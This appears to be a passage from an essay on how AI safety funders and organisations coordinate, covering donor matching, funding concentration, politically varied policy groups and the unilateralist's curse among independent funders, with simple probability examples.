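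Sharing information becomes more valuable as a community grows, because more people can use it. Todd pointed out that helping a thousand people have 1 per cent more impact is like adding ten people. False information can do just as much damage. One commenter on Wei Dai's post recalled suggesting that work on raising human intelligence needed more staff and money, and being told that MIRI was surely already doing it, when it was not. An organisation can help prevent such misunderstandings by announcing what it does not plan to do, as MIRI did with outreach in 2013.

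Groups can also trade when their aims differ. Todd imagined a poverty charity and an animal charity that each know a donor better suited to the other. Introducing that donor takes very little effort and could bring the other charity a large gift.

Funders can make agreements too. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match other donors' gifts to MIRI, up to $1.6 million. This gave small donors a reason not to wait for the large one, because each dollar they gave, up to that limit, brought in another.

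However, a matched dollar does not necessarily do twice as much good. If the fund would otherwise have given its dollar to projects 80 per cent as good as MIRI, the donor's matched dollar does as much good as an unmatched donation of $1.20 to MIRI. The condition is also risky, because if small donors had given only $500,000, MIRI would have lost $1.1 million that the fund was willing to provide. In fact, they gave enough to secure the whole match.

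### Relying on one organisation or one funder

When organisations specialise, each becomes harder to replace. If only one institute does a certain kind of work and has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, it has a 40 per cent chance of closing within ten years. If a second institute does the same work and has the same, independent risk of closing, the chance that both close in that time is only 16 per cent. Paying for both is wasteful if a new institute could start within months, but sensible if it would need years to recruit experts and earn officials' trust.

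AI safety funding depends heavily on one organisation. Coefficient Giving's commitments equalled about 62 per cent of the 2025 grants that Manifund recorded, and its plans for 2026 come to at least 54 per cent of Manifund's estimate for that year. The OpenAI Foundation would provide another 14 per cent, so the two funders may provide about two thirds of the 2026 total.

These percentages are too rough to show whether funding is becoming less concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation is also an awkward alternative for groups that want to criticise AI companies, since it is tied to one of them.

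A dominant funder doesn't have to wait for other funders, and it doesn't duplicate their staff. But if it wrongly rejects a good project, the project may have no other source of funding. If three funders each wrongly reject 30 per cent of good projects and judge independently, all three will reject only 2.7 per cent of them.

Todd guessed in 2024 that $1 billion in a new, independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). When a reader asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was allocating its grants very inefficiently, Todd replied that if the community had $20 billion to give away, a 10 per cent improvement in its decisions would be worth $2 billion. More funders might also attract talented people who don't want their careers to depend on a few decision-makers.

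He added that a new foundation could fund good projects that Open Philanthropy had missed. With a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's capital, it would need to find only one such grant for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made. If those grants were twice as good as Open Philanthropy's weakest grants, the money would do twice as much good.

Another reader objected that the new foundation would have to achieve this on average, after paying its own staff. It would also fund some projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported. Todd agreed that this would reduce the benefit.

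His arithmetic is correct, but a 10 per cent improvement in everyone's decisions is a lot to expect from one foundation of that size. The argument about gaps is stronger because some gaps are easy to find. Todd estimated that philanthropists gave only about $30 million a year in total to nuclear security. He thought the field would suit medium-sized donors willing to specialise, since Open Philanthropy's staff might do more good by making larger grants in areas they already knew.

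### Organisations with the same politics

Organisations with different roles can still share a reputation. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht (2025) argues that AI safety policy groups hold similar views and rarely disagree in public. He attributes this to a few funders, above all Open Philanthropy, deciding which groups to support, a few universities supplying most of the staff, and new groups copying the methods of successful ones.

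As a result, politicians tend to see a single movement and blame all of it for one group's mistake. Leicht thinks this happened after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, when the damage spread well beyond the groups that had campaigned hardest for the bill. If each of 20 groups has an independent 3 per cent chance of a serious scandal in a given year, the chance of at least one scandal is 46 per cent. If outsiders could tell the groups apart, each group would mostly have to worry about its own 3 per cent chance.

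Leicht therefore wants some groups to be openly Republican, some openly left-wing and others devoted to a single issue. One group could work with unions that fear job losses, while another could advise security officials who would distrust an ally of the unions. A Republican group would be more likely to keep its influence under a Republican president. Nationality matters too. Senator Ted Cruz portrayed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, as a foreign agent. That attack would not work against a plainly American group.

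He would also separate research from campaigning, which many groups combine. Researchers who want both parties to trust their findings need to seem neutral, whereas campaigners may need to provoke people. At MIRI, one team warns the public that superintelligence would kill everyone, and another drafts agreements for officials. Officials still meet MIRI's staff, but the warnings may have put off others, whom MIRI is less likely to hear from.

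Leicht supports his case with examples rather than measurements, and some are open to dispute. He calls the actions of Extinction Rebellion "provably counterproductive", but the evidence on protests is too weak to prove that. Opponents could continue to treat different groups as one movement, especially if the same foundation funds them all. Openly partisan groups might turn AI safety into a party issue, with each side rejecting whatever the other proposed.

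He insists that the differences must be real, because people rarely believe pretence. A foundation that wants political variety must therefore be willing to fund people who will sometimes oppose its other grantees. Partisan groups could also raise money from partisan donors, which would make them less dependent on the few foundations that support AI safety now.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

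Having more independent funders protects good projects from one funder's mistake, but it also gives harmful projects more chances to find support. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic funder can support a project that all the others rejected.

Suppose a project would do 1 unit of harm. Each funder is honest and estimates the project's value correctly on average, but with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each funds the project if their estimate is above zero.

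| Funders who could act alone | Chance that at least one funds the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five funders agreed to go ahead only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a harmful project going ahead would fall from 58 to 3 per cent. The agreement would rarely block a good project, since one that did 1 unit of good would still have a 97 per cent chance of approval. Requiring all five to agree would be much worse, because the good project's chance would fall to 42 per cent.

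Funders who can't vote together can each demand stronger evidence. If each of the five funded the project only when its own estimate was above about 0.8, the chance that at least one funded it would fall to 16 per cent, the same as with a single funder.

Voting helps only if the funders make different mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed report, they may all make the same mistake. If a project's failure would only waste money, the most enthusiastic funder can decide without a vote.

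A project that could do lasting harm needs more caution, because other organisations cannot undo the damage if whoever went ahead with it was too optimistic. Wei Dai objected to an extreme example, a small team deciding for itself when to switch on a superintelligence. A publicity stunt or a paper on a dangerous virus is a more ordinary example. A funder who rejects such a project as too dangerous should tell other likely funders why, or the applicant may keep asking until somebody says yes.
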